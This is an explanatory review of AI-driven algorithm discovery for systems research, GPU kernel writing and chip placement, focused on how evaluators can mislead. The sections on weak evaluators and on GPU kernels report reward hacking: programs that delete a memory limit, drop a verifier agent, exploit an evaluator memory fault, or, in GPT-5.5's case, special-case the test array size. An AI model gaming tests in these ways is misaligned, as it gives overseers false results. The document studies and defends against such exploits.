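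Even with these limits, the method could still apply to many systems problems, since more than a third of the papers at five leading systems conferences have a performance algorithm as their main contribution. But the Berkeley researchers chose problems that suited the method and already had a simulator, several of them from their own earlier papers, so their success rate is weak evidence of how the method would do on a problem picked at random.

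### The effect of the problem description

Cheng and colleagues also varied the set-up to see what helped. They made most of these comparisons on one or two tasks, so the results are better read as practical tips than general laws.

Starting the search from the strongest program does not always produce the best result. For reordering tables, starting every island from the best published program capped the score at 0.74, while starting from a mix of simple and advanced programs reached 0.7755. For spot instances, a simple greedy policy was a better starting point than Uniform Progress, because starting from Uniform Progress kept the search close to that policy's design.

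Hints helped when a search was stuck. A hint about proportional allocation raised the load balancer's score by 28%. On the cloud-copying task, progress stopped after eight iterations until the researchers suggested that destinations could share a route, which raised the score by 48%. But a hint about batching made the transaction scheduler worse, and without it OpenEvolve found a policy that was 30% faster. The researchers therefore advise starting without hints and adding them only when the score stops rising. Some of the searches still need a person who knows the field to guide them.

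### Weak evaluators and noisy ones

Several searches led to reward hacking. One load balancer gave zero weight to 97% of the experts, which made the rest easy to balance. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. A program for placing models on GPUs deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued as if memory were unlimited. In the cloud-copying task, a program left out some of the data, which cut costs by 90%. When the score for a team of AI agents penalised verification failures, the search removed the verifying agent. The team then completed 30% of its programming tasks, down from 53%.

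The memory and data-copying exploits appeared when the model could rewrite the whole file. Allowing edits only to marked sections, as AlphaEvolve does, would have stopped the model from changing the memory limit. It would not have prevented the load-balancer exploit, which called for a better definition of a valid answer.

In the congestion task, scores were noisy because the simulator starts data flows at slightly random times. GEPA rejects a new program that does not beat its parent on a small sample, and with noisy scores it rejected 89% to 97% of proposals. With GPT-5, all three GEPA runs ended at exactly the human design's score, so GEPA apparently never improved on that design. OpenEvolve, which keeps a larger mix of programs, did better. The researchers recommend scoring each program several times and using the median.

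### How much feedback to give

On the spot-instance task, the researchers compared three levels of feedback. The final policy cut costs by 7.7% when the model was given only the overall cost, by 13.0% when it was also given the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it was given a full breakdown of every workload. According to the researchers, the full breakdown did worse than the five cases because too much detail leads the model to fit its policy to those particular workloads. That is plausible, but the length of the report could also have made the main problem harder for the model to identify.

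Failed programs can be worth repairing. One attempt at reordering tables ran past its 600-second limit. OpenEvolve repaired it, and the new version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. ShinkaEvolve's periodic advice was less reliable. It led the model-placement search to a better method, but in the cloud-copying task its suggestion to reuse the same network links caused congestion and lowered scores.

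### Fitting the test workload

A policy can also fit its test workloads too closely. Cheng and colleagues report that spot-instance policies did worse on new workloads when the search had used only one pattern of availability. But the appendix they cite compares searches on 3% and 100% of the training data and describes similar curves and the same ranking of policies, which is weak evidence for this risk.

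Even a varied set of workloads becomes a less reliable test the more a search reuses it. GEPA tests candidates on the same validation cases throughout a search and returns the one with the best average, so some of its final score may be luck. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) proposes making many changes to several parent candidates at once before looking at the results, so that the search adapts to the validation cases less often for the same number of proposals.

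### When the simulator is wrong

Good performance on new workloads is not enough if the simulator differs from the real system. Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AI-Driven Research for Databases* when they tried to improve how the database PostgreSQL decides which data to keep in memory. They needed a simulator because one test on the real database would take over an hour.

Their first simulator copied PostgreSQL's internal structures closely but left out information about upcoming reads that was available to other parts of the database, so the search could not discover policies that depended on it. Looser versions allowed methods that would be impractical in a real database, such as examining all of memory for every decision. The researchers then had an AI revise the simulator in an outer loop. In each round, the search evolved policies in the simulator, and the best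 ones ran in PostgreSQL to show where the simulator was wrong. In tests on the real database, the final policy found the data it needed in memory up to 19.8% more often than the best published policy.

The simulator could change between rounds, which looks like a breach of the rule that an agent must not change its own evaluator. This is acceptable because the policies also ran in PostgreSQL, a real database, and running them there would expose a simulator that rewarded bad policies.

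Standard cost estimates can be just as misleading. In the group's work on choosing database indexes, which speed up searches, one existing method cut the estimated cost by 49.7% and another by 42.6%, but queries ran 8% slower with the first method than with the second. The estimates counted every read as a disk read, although much of the data was already in memory. A loop that chose between the methods by estimated cost would have kept the slower one.

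A simulator need not be perfect, as long as it ranks designs correctly. Suppose it leaves out a delay of 5 milliseconds on every network transfer. It predicts 100 milliseconds for design A, which makes one transfer, and 95 for design B, which makes three. The true times are 105 and 110, so the simulator ranks the slower design first. On another workload, it might predict 100 for A and 80 for B. The true times would then be 105 and 95, so the ranking would be correct despite the same omission.

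Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested whether language models can tell these situations apart. They put seven deliberate faults into a simulator of language-model serving and built 29 pairs of problems. In each pair, the faulty simulator recommends the same design for both problems, but the original simulator agrees for only one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while the other 11 models did so in fewer than half. About a quarter of the answers that correctly identified the fault still gave the wrong design. The best recent models can therefore catch many such errors if they can read the simulator's code. Since the original simulator supplied the answer key, the test does not show how often the models would be right about real machines.

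### What is left for researchers

Marc Brooker, in *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?*, accepts the case for reliable evaluators but disputes its consequences. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that academic systems research is already short of well-chosen problems, partly because researchers are cut off from the people who use these systems. Choosing a problem also takes more experience and taste than optimising a number. If optimising becomes almost effortless, the field could end up with "100x more papers and 10x less insight". His example is TPC-C, a database benchmark that researchers and companies have been overfitting for years and that he considers almost meaningless as a picture of real use. TPC-C is one of the five workloads in Berkeley's transaction-scheduling task.

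Cheng and colleagues agree that choosing and defining problems will be the researcher's main job. They compare the researcher to an academic adviser who sets the direction for a team of AI assistants and judges the results. In the October version they also predict that the field will grow, because people who are not expert problem solvers will be able to contribute. Brooker worries about what those people will work on. The Berkeley results can't resolve that concern, because people chose all ten problems and decided what counted as a good solution.

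The group's own survey suggests a limit on how much time the frameworks can save. The 31 doctoral students surveyed, all in systems research, spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. By the same arithmetic as for the Gemini kernel, removing all of that work would make a project at most 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the time goes to tasks the frameworks don't change, such as choosing the problem, building the evaluator and writing the paper.

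Cheng and colleagues nevertheless expect a "virtuous cycle" in which these frameworks improve themselves and discoveries accelerate. None of their ten tasks tested this. EvoX comes closer, because during a search it rewrites its own rules for selecting and combining programs. UC Berkeley reports a median improvement of 34% for the newer frameworks on 172 computing problems. That is evidence of better search, but it does not show that EvoX's later rules are better than its earlier ones at producing the next improvement.

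## GPU kernels: fast code that exploited faults in the test

A loop that writes code for graphics processors (GPUs) needs no simulator, because it can run every candidate on the real chip. Each calculation in an AI model, such as multiplying two matrices, runs on the GPU as a kernel. Researchers rarely write kernels themselves. They describe a model in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, which calls a ready-made kernel for each step. This often wastes time, because each kernel writes its result to the GPU's main memory and the next one has to read it back. An expert can avoid these transfers by *fusing* several steps into one kernel, usually written in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform.

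Few people can write fast GPU kernels well, and it takes them a long time. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that FlashAttention, the first efficient kernel for attention, appeared five years after the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A version for NVIDIA's Hopper chips came two years after the chips were released.

Writing GPU kernels looks well suited to automation because PyTorch's own version supplies the right answers and a clock measures the speed. With the Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, so it could not affect the result. An agent that writes a whole kernel can get the result wrong, so the loop is reliable only if its test catches incorrect kernels.

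### How KernelBench scores a kernel

KernelBench has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and 50 complete neural networks. The language model receives a PyTorch program, along with the code that generates the test inputs, and must write a faster replacement. The benchmark runs both programs on five random inputs and compares the outputs. It also times each program over 100 runs and divides PyTorch's average time by the new program's to get the speedup. The score is

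```
fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch) / (all tasks)
```

If a model wrote correct kernels for 200 of the 250 tasks, and 50 of those kernels were faster than PyTorch, its fast_0 would be 80% and its fast_1 would be 20%. In February 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks with one attempt at each. When models could revise their code after seeing error messages and timings, the best score on the short sequences rose from 36% to 72%.

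To check whether five inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty kernels were correct on every input, and 19 gave wrong values on every input. The rest crashed, failed to compile or gave output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, which is good evidence that five inputs catch ordinary mistakes. But the 100 inputs were of the same kind as the five, so the experiment could not expose a kernel that works only on that kind of input.

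### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that translated PyTorch programs into CUDA and then sped them up by evolutionary search. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. A few operations ran 50 or more times faster. The publicity stressed the larger gains, and the company promised speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025).

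Sakana already knew that its system could cheat, and had thrown out some early results that reused the output of a previous PyTorch run. It also published more than 17,000 of the kernels, so outsiders could check them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user found a kernel that ran three times slower than the original, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in Sakana's code. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluator, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

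Within four days of the announcement, Sakana confirmed the fault, said the system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks, and apologised. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to the news site Techmeme.

Six days before the announcement, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had described a similar fault. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had read the solutions and found a kernel that was far too fast to be real. The memory assigned to the kernel's output probably still held PyTorch's correct answer. METR had also removed 45 of KernelBench's tasks, many because a program could pass them without doing the work.

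Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September. They ran an updated system on the 200 single operations and short sequences and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, or 1.49 times without the tasks they judged to be flawed.

Cheating accounts for only part of that drop. The list of flawed tasks has more than 80 entries, most of them included because a language model judged the PyTorch program inefficient. One such program multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch program processes all the zeros, while the evolved kernel multiplies each row by one number. The kernel is about 51 times faster and gives the right answer, but a programmer could have made the same change in PyTorch without writing a kernel.

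Lange and colleagues built their own benchmark, robust-kbench, which varied the inputs and the networks' starting weights, measured time in several ways, and added the calculations needed for training. The original system had covered only running finished models, although journalists reported that it sped up training. The best kernels were now up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, with smaller gains on the training calculations. Kernels for two simple operations did worse on array sizes that the search had not used, a sign of over-fitting, but a kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

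### How a program can pass without doing the work

Suppose the task is to average 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. The right answer is almost always very close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. This program ignores its input:

```
def average(numbers):
    return 0.5
```

KernelBench originally accepted answers within 0.01 of the reference. At that tolerance, the program would pass all five tests about 99.7% of the time and run extremely fast because it reads no data. METR found real tasks with this weakness, including averages over large arrays.

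With a tolerance of 0.0001, the program would pass any one test only about 3% of the time. But a tight tolerance can also reject correct kernels, because computers round their results and a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order gets a slightly different total. *The FM Agent* (2025) used 0.0001, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, chose 0.001 because they expected rounding alone to cause errors of about 0.0006. Changing the inputs is a better fix. If the test triples every number, the correct average becomes 1.5 and the program fails.

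Neither repair helps when a task has the same right answer for every input, so the task has to be changed or dropped. For example, an operation called softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. If the list has 1,000 numbers, the average of the fractions is always 0.001, and a program that returns 0.001 without reading the list is always correct. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose right answer is always zero, on which a program that returned zeros could score a speedup of 30 to 200 times.

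Test inputs can also be too narrow. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. KernelBench tested it only on positive numbers, so a program could pass by returning its input unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that did this when the array had exactly the size used in the test, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. For any other size, the program ran a genuine kernel, so testing it on other sizes would have missed the fault. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate, and the size check does suggest that the model wrote the shortcut for the test.

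### Repairs, and what each one catches

Zhang and colleagues kept the array sizes fixed and ran hidden tests on the original inputs, on the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on the inputs with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs caught the ReLU shortcut and most of the other failures. Scaling the inputs caught formulas that are accurate only for numbers of a certain size, which are usually honest mistakes. The test values also have to stay secret. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) lets an agent practise against a scoring tool but draws the inputs for the final grade separately, so the agent cannot tune its code to them.

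Timed runs also need new inputs, because otherwise a program can calculate the answer once, store it and return the stored copy each time. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, early runs with this kind of fault showed speedups of more than 1,000 times. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) randomises the inputs across several correctness checks, and before each timed run it clears the GPU's fast memory and moves the data to a new address.

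Other programs do their work where the clock does not measure it. One independent check is to calculate how fast the chip could possibly go. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers, works this out for multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on an NVIDIA H100:

```
arithmetic: 137 billion operations / 990 trillion per second  = about 0.14 ms
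memory:     about 100 megabytes / 3.35 terabytes per second   = about 0.03 ms
```

Any program that appears to finish in less than 0.14 milliseconds must have skipped some of the work or done some of it outside the timed period. Checking for this takes almost no effort, but it catches only impossible results, so a program that cheats to get a believable twofold speedup would pass.

Isolation keeps a candidate program away from the answers and the evaluator's settings. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) prevents candidates from reading results that PyTorch left in memory and, before timing the reference, restores any numerical settings they might have changed. *CANN Bench* (2026) runs each operation in a new process. *KernelGenBench* (2026) checks whether the submitted kernel did the work by running the program again with a kernel that does nothing in its place. If the output is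 the same, the submitted kernel didn't produce it.

Some researchers also tell the agent not to cheat. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) added rules to every agent's prompt in response to its false speedups. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* includes such rules too but does not rely on them for enforcement, which seems wiser because a rule in a prompt works only if the agent follows it.

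The Stanford lab still recommends reading any program with a very high score, because models find new exploits after people have fixed the old ones. Language models can do some of the screening. The models that Lange and colleagues tuned to find faulty kernels were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. That is accurate enough to decide which kernels to test first on a GPU, but not to decide whether a kernel is correct.

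### How common false speedups are

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026. On 14% of the tasks, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed KernelBench's own test but failed a hidden one. Some of these failures were numerical mistakes, so the share with deliberate shortcuts must be lower. After applying the stricter tests, the researchers had two language models review the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and people confirmed that four, just under 1% of the 453, exploited the test. The models may have missed others.

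*HPCAgent-Bench*, which covers code for ordinary processors as well as GPUs, had a similarly low rate. Its automatic checks flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions, or 0.5%, for people to inspect. But this rate depends on the benchmark's defences, and when the researchers relaxed them, agents took advantage. For example, two programs in a test of ordinary processors secretly ran their calculations on a GPU.

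KernelBench made models look better than they were mainly because it compared their kernels with a needlessly slow PyTorch setup, rather than because the models cheated. NVIDIA's recent chips have special circuits that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. PyTorch users can turn them on with one line of code, but KernelBench had left them off. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 times under the standard test to 0.88 times under the stricter one, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the fall came from turning the circuits on. On the short sequences, this cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88 times, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85.

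### Gains that survive stricter tests

The figure of 0.88 understates how useful these kernels are. An engineer would use a new kernel only where it was faster than PyTorch's, and GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. The model also could not test and revise its code, although the researchers kept the fastest correct kernel out of five samples.

Some of the gains were large. For GELU, another common step in neural networks, PyTorch ran seven kernels in a row. GPT-5.5 fused them into one that read and wrote main memory only once, passed every hidden test and ran 8.5 times as fast. Fusion also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default. GPT-5.5's code averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the short sequences, because the matrix multiplication took less time and the unnecessary memory reads and writes made up more of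 PyTorch's total.

In February 2025, METR let its agent make up to 300 attempts per task, and OpenAI's small o3-mini model reached an average speedup of 1.81 times. This can't be compared with the 0.88, because METR counted a failed attempt as no change, so its average could not fall below 1. METR also calculated that, on average, optimising a program with o3-mini saved money if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on an H100. A human expert often costs thousands of dollars per kernel, so agents can be worthwhile on projects too small to justify hiring one.

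Beating ordinary PyTorch is a modest goal because large AI companies use kernels that experts have spent years improving. *FastKernels* (2026) therefore compares agents' kernels with those in leading software for running language models. In early 2025, METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written attention kernel, to new requirements.

By November 2026, agents could beat the experts' kernels in many cases. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes KernelSeek, an agent that wrote attention kernels for NVIDIA's Hopper chips and the newer Blackwell chips without using any of the usual libraries. Compared with the fastest existing kernel for each workload, KernelSeek's kernels were on average 1.10 times as fast across 182 workloads on Hopper and 1.07 times as fast across 124 on Blackwell. NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN, was the fastest existing option on 92 of the Blackwell workloads,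 and it was faster than KernelSeek's kernels at two common jobs, processing long prompts and generating text for many users at once.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, people still designed the tests and stepped in when the search stalled, sometimes providing a reference that the agents had failed to find, but they did not edit the kernels.

If attention took up 30% of a model's running time, an attention kernel 1.10 times as fast would cut the total running time by 2.7%, by the same calculation as for the Gemini kernel.

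## Chip layout: quick estimates against finished chips

An agent that designs a chip must work from estimates because the chip doesn't exist yet, whereas an agent that writes GPU kernels can time each attempt on a real chip in a fraction of a second. More accurate estimates take much longer to produce.

### Why a layout has three evaluators

A large chip design can contain millions of tiny logic circuits (standard cells) and a few hundred much larger blocks (macros), many of which are memories. *Macro placement* means choosing a position for each macro. Software then fits the cells around the macros and routes the wires. A poor placement makes some wires so long that signals arrive late, or forces too many wires through one narrow gap. Partcl and Hudson River Trading's *macro place challenge 2026*, a public contest, estimates that a few hundred macros can be placed in about 10⁸⁰⁰ ways.

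Engineers can judge a placement in three ways. A formula gives a proxy score in seconds. Commercial design software can complete the layout and calculate its wire length, power use and timing, which takes hours, or days for a large chip. Only a manufactured chip shows how the design behaves in practice, and manufacturing takes months. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of sending one design to the factory at up to tens of millions of dollars.

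A program that learns by trial and error needs thousands of examples, and the design software takes several hours to evaluate each one. *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021) therefore uses a formula instead of the software to provide feedback during learning.

### How AlphaChip learned to place blocks

Google made the same choice with AlphaChip. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first paper on the system, calls the output of commercial design software the "true reward", but the system trains on an approximation that is faster to compute.

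AlphaChip contains no language model. It is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning. It divides the chip into a grid and places the large blocks one at a time. A simpler method then positions the standard cells in clusters, and a program calculates the proxy score:

```
proxy = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion     (lower is better)
```

The program estimates the length of each connection from the smallest rectangle that encloses its endpoints. Density measures how full the most crowded parts of the grid are, and congestion measures how much wiring the busiest parts must carry. The network is adjusted to make low scores more likely, then produces another layout. The weights used in the score are a matter of judgement. Google's public code sets the density weight to 1.0 by default, but Google engineers advised outside researchers to use 0.5.

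Google first trained AlphaChip's network on 20 blocks from its TPU chips, so that it could apply what it had learned to new blocks. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers, who needed months.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to replicate this result. Their paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; thoroughly revised in 2025), found that AlphaChip did worse than human experts and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps the improvements, but also accepts some bad changes early on so that it doesn't get stuck.

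Google's researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean objected to the 2023 version in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They pointed out that the San Diego group had skipped the pre-training, and compared this to testing a Go program that had never seen a game. The group had also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped some training runs too early, and tested on older chip technology. According to Communications of the ACM, the San Diego group replied that it could not repeat the pre-training because Google had released neither the 20 blocks nor the code. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training only means running the public code on several designs. That is true, but doing so would not have reproduced Google's trained network.

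*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated. The next day, it retracted a favourable commentary by Andrew Kahng, who had reviewed the paper for the journal and later changed his mind, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). Kahng is also one of the San Diego researchers. Goldie and colleagues say a *Nature* editor concluded in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, the journal published an addendum by the Google team and removed the warning. Igor Markov, another critic, still accused the team of cherry-picking and misreporting results. Goldie and colleagues deny this and note that Markov worked for a company that sells competing tools.

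The 2025 revision dealt with most of Google's objections. Cheng and colleagues started from a trained network that Google had released in August 2024, used 256 data-collection processes, trained for up to twice as long as Google's instructions suggest, and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. Across three designs in three technologies, annealing had the best proxy score in six of the nine cases, and a version of AlphaChip had the best score in the other three. On the two larger designs, human layouts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip's on the final measurements in five of six cases. AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on one design, compared with 900 for annealing and fewer than three for a commercial tool.

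Some of the San Diego results favour AlphaChip. By the group's count, its layouts had better total timing than those from annealing in six of the nine cases. On a design with 532 large blocks, training from scratch failed, but the pre-trained network found a good layout. On the smaller designs, pre-training saved little time, although Google had reported large savings.

Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips. In a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in 2020, engineers ranked AlphaChip's layout above one commercial tool's on 13 blocks and below it on 4, and above another tool's on 15 and below it on 1. The rest were ties. Google used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper. Google's use of the layouts is persuasive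 evidence that they are good, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the blocks are secret.

Goldie and colleagues also say that the San Diego group's commercial tool was newer than AlphaChip and may have borrowed from it. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried a 2019 version of the tool on one design. The resulting layout had 13% shorter wires than AlphaChip's but somewhat worse total timing. The public evidence does not show that AlphaChip beats well-tuned older methods. No outside group had published a successful replication of the *Nature* results by November 2025.

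### How two layouts can swap ranks

The San Diego results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, show how much the ranking depends on the evaluator. The last column gives the total time by which signals arrive late, according to commercial design software.

| Layout | Wire length | Density | Congestion | Proxy, density weight 0.5 | Proxy, density weight 1.0 | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
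| Annealing | 0.054 | 0.711 | 0.936 | 0.878 | 1.233 | 3,013 |
| Commercial tool | 0.050 | 0.882 | 1.066 | 1.024 | 1.465 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 0.096 | 0.790 | 1.132 | 1.057 | 1.452 | 1,203 |
| Human expert | 0.054 | 1.158 | 1.260 | 1.263 | 1.842 | 322 |

With a density weight of 0.5, the commercial tool's layout scores 0.050 + 0.441 + 0.533 = 1.024 and beats AlphaChip's (lower is better). Raising the weight to 1.0 reverses the ranking of the same two layouts, because AlphaChip's is less crowded. It then scores 1.452, and the commercial tool's scores 1.465.

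Replacing the proxy with timing has a larger effect. Annealing's layout has the best proxy score and the human expert's has the worst, but the expert's layout has about a ninth of the total lateness. Its finished wires are also shorter, and it uses slightly less power. A loop that kept whichever layout had the lower proxy score would have discarded the better one.

To see how often this happens, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of another processor, all with fairly good proxy scores, and ran each through the design software. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of layouts that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation between the proxy score and total timing was 0.09. If there were no ties, the layout with the better proxy score had the better timing in about 55% of pairs, compared with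 50% expected by chance. For wire length, the correlation was 0.40, or agreement in 70% of pairs.

Goldie and colleagues had criticised a similar calculation in the 2023 version for leaving out layouts with poor scores. This criticism is fair because a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation, and the proxy may still be good at rejecting bad layouts. But a search soon reaches the good layouts, and the proxy gives little guidance on which of those have better timing. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) also found that quick measures are often inconsistent with a finished design's power, performance and area.

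Even the timing results from the design software depend partly on chance. When the San Diego group trained AlphaChip nine times on the same design, the proxy scores were within about 3% of each other, but total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one method produces better timing than another.

In the 2026 placement contest, Partcl and Hudson River Trading rank all entries by the proxy, then run the top seven through OpenROAD, an open-source set of layout tools, to measure timing and area, partly on hidden designs. Contestants may not change the evaluator. Naveen Venkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First* describes an entry that evaluated 11.7 million candidate moves and kept 2% of them. Its average proxy score was 0.951, compared with 1.458 for the better of the two baseline methods. The account includes no timing results, so it does not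 show whether the layouts would make better chips.

### What agents completed in 2026, and what people supplied

AlphaChip handles one step of chip design, but language-model agents now write circuit descriptions, test them and run the layout software. The AI company Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple processor, a simulator of the processor's instruction set, and manuals. In 12 hours, the agent produced a complete layout that would run at 1.48 gigahertz, according to the layout tools. Krishna and colleagues compare the processor's performance to that of a low-end Intel chip from 2011. The layout used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and they do not report manufacturing the chip.

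The agent's judgement was sometimes poor. At one point, it assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would make a circuit faster, as if circuits ran line by line like software. This mistake was corrected using timing reports. The engineers also had to limit the average number of clock cycles the processor could use per instruction, because the agent sometimes produced a much slower design without that limit.

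Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported a larger project. A new agent took 80 hours to turn a research paper on compressing a language model's memory into a hardware accelerator. It laid out the design for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. People supplied the goal, the target clock speed, the number formats and existing software to test against. The team now considers human review the main bottleneck.

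Agents have also improved at AlphaChip's task. *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026) describes agents that place blocks by following written rules, such as lining blocks up and leaving space near the chip's connections. On BlackParrot, their layout had a total lateness of 140 nanoseconds, against 322 for the human expert's and 356 for the better commercial tool's. Their layout of a second, smaller design also had the best timing, but their wires were longer than the commercial tools' on both designs. Experts wrote the rules, and two designs are a small sample for such a noisy measurement.

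In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote higher-level code, used a compiler to turn it into a circuit description, and then refined the result. On 11 tasks, these circuits were on average 2.6 times as fast as those that agents described directly.

Beginners can now produce small designs. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), 18 high-school students with no experience split into eight groups, and every group used a chat agent to finish a simple graphics chip design within 90 minutes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists agent products that Cadence and Siemens, two large makers of chip-design software, announced in February 2026.

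### Which results a computer can check exactly

| What needs checking | Method | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| A rewritten circuit does the same as the old one | Formal equivalence check | Correct for every input |
| Blocks do not overlap | Geometry | Exact |
| A new circuit does what its designers want | Simulation against a reference | Correct in the cases tested |
| Speed and power of a finished layout | Design software | An estimate |
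| Quality of a block placement during a search | Proxy formula | A rough estimate |

A formal equivalence check suits changes like AlphaEvolve's rewrite of a TPU circuit. It looks for an input on which the old and new circuits would give different outputs, and if it proves that none exists, the rewrite is safe. A 2026 contest at the chip-design conference ISPD rejects any entry that fails this check or breaks the placement rules, then estimates the timing of the remaining entries. Ghose and colleagues recommend checking correctness first for agents in general, because an agent whose score mixes correctness with speed might give up some correctness for speed.

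An equivalence check needs an existing circuit to compare with, which a new design lacks. Design Conductor instead ran test programs on its processor and compared the results with those of the instruction-set simulator. Design Conductor 2.0 generated 918,000 tests for a circuit that adds and subtracts two 32-bit numbers. The circuit has about 18 quintillion possible input pairs, so the tests covered roughly one in 20 trillion. They included awkward cases that designers know to look for, which makes them much better than a random sample, but they don't prove that the circuit is correct.

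The accelerator's tests had a larger gap. Verkor had few simulation servers, so the agent tested the complete design on only 64 tokens (pieces of text) at a time. Krishna and colleagues say they could test 32,000 with more equipment. The tests would have missed a fault that appears only with long texts. Software developers can fix such a fault after release, but a chip company might have to pay for a new set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuit. For the most advanced chips, a set costs an estimated $30 million or more.

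### How slow feedback limits the number of rounds

Suppose a proxy score takes one second, a full run of the design software four hours, and a manufactured chip four months. Testing one design after another, a loop could complete this many rounds in a year:

```
proxy score:             31,500,000
design software:              2,190
manufactured chip:                3
```

A search like AlphaEvolve's, which needs thousands of samples, could get feedback from the design software if it ran many tests at once. Feedback from manufactured chips would be too slow, because results take months to arrive even when engineers put many test circuits on one chip.

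One way to cope is to test designs in stages, starting with the quickest tests, as AlphaEvolve does. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026), agents improved a processor this way. For three of the adopted changes, the agents wrote 29 candidates, simulated 27, built six for an FPGA and ran two on the board. People set the goals, suggested the main design directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

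A short test can also pass the wrong design. One candidate used fewer clock cycles than the existing processor over ten repetitions of a benchmark program, but 10% more than the existing processor over 8,000 repetitions on the board. The part of the processor that predicts when to delay reading from memory had become stuck after 237 repetitions, and the processor stayed slow from then on. Even a test of 200 repetitions would have missed this. The agents rejected the candidate, traced the fault and chose a fix.

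Another way is to make the accurate test faster. A full simulation of the final processor took 3.9 hours, while building it on the FPGA and running the same test took 24.5 minutes. That allows about 59 rounds a day instead of six. But an FPGA only reproduces a custom chip's logic, not its final speed or power use, so a company designing one would still depend on estimates for those.

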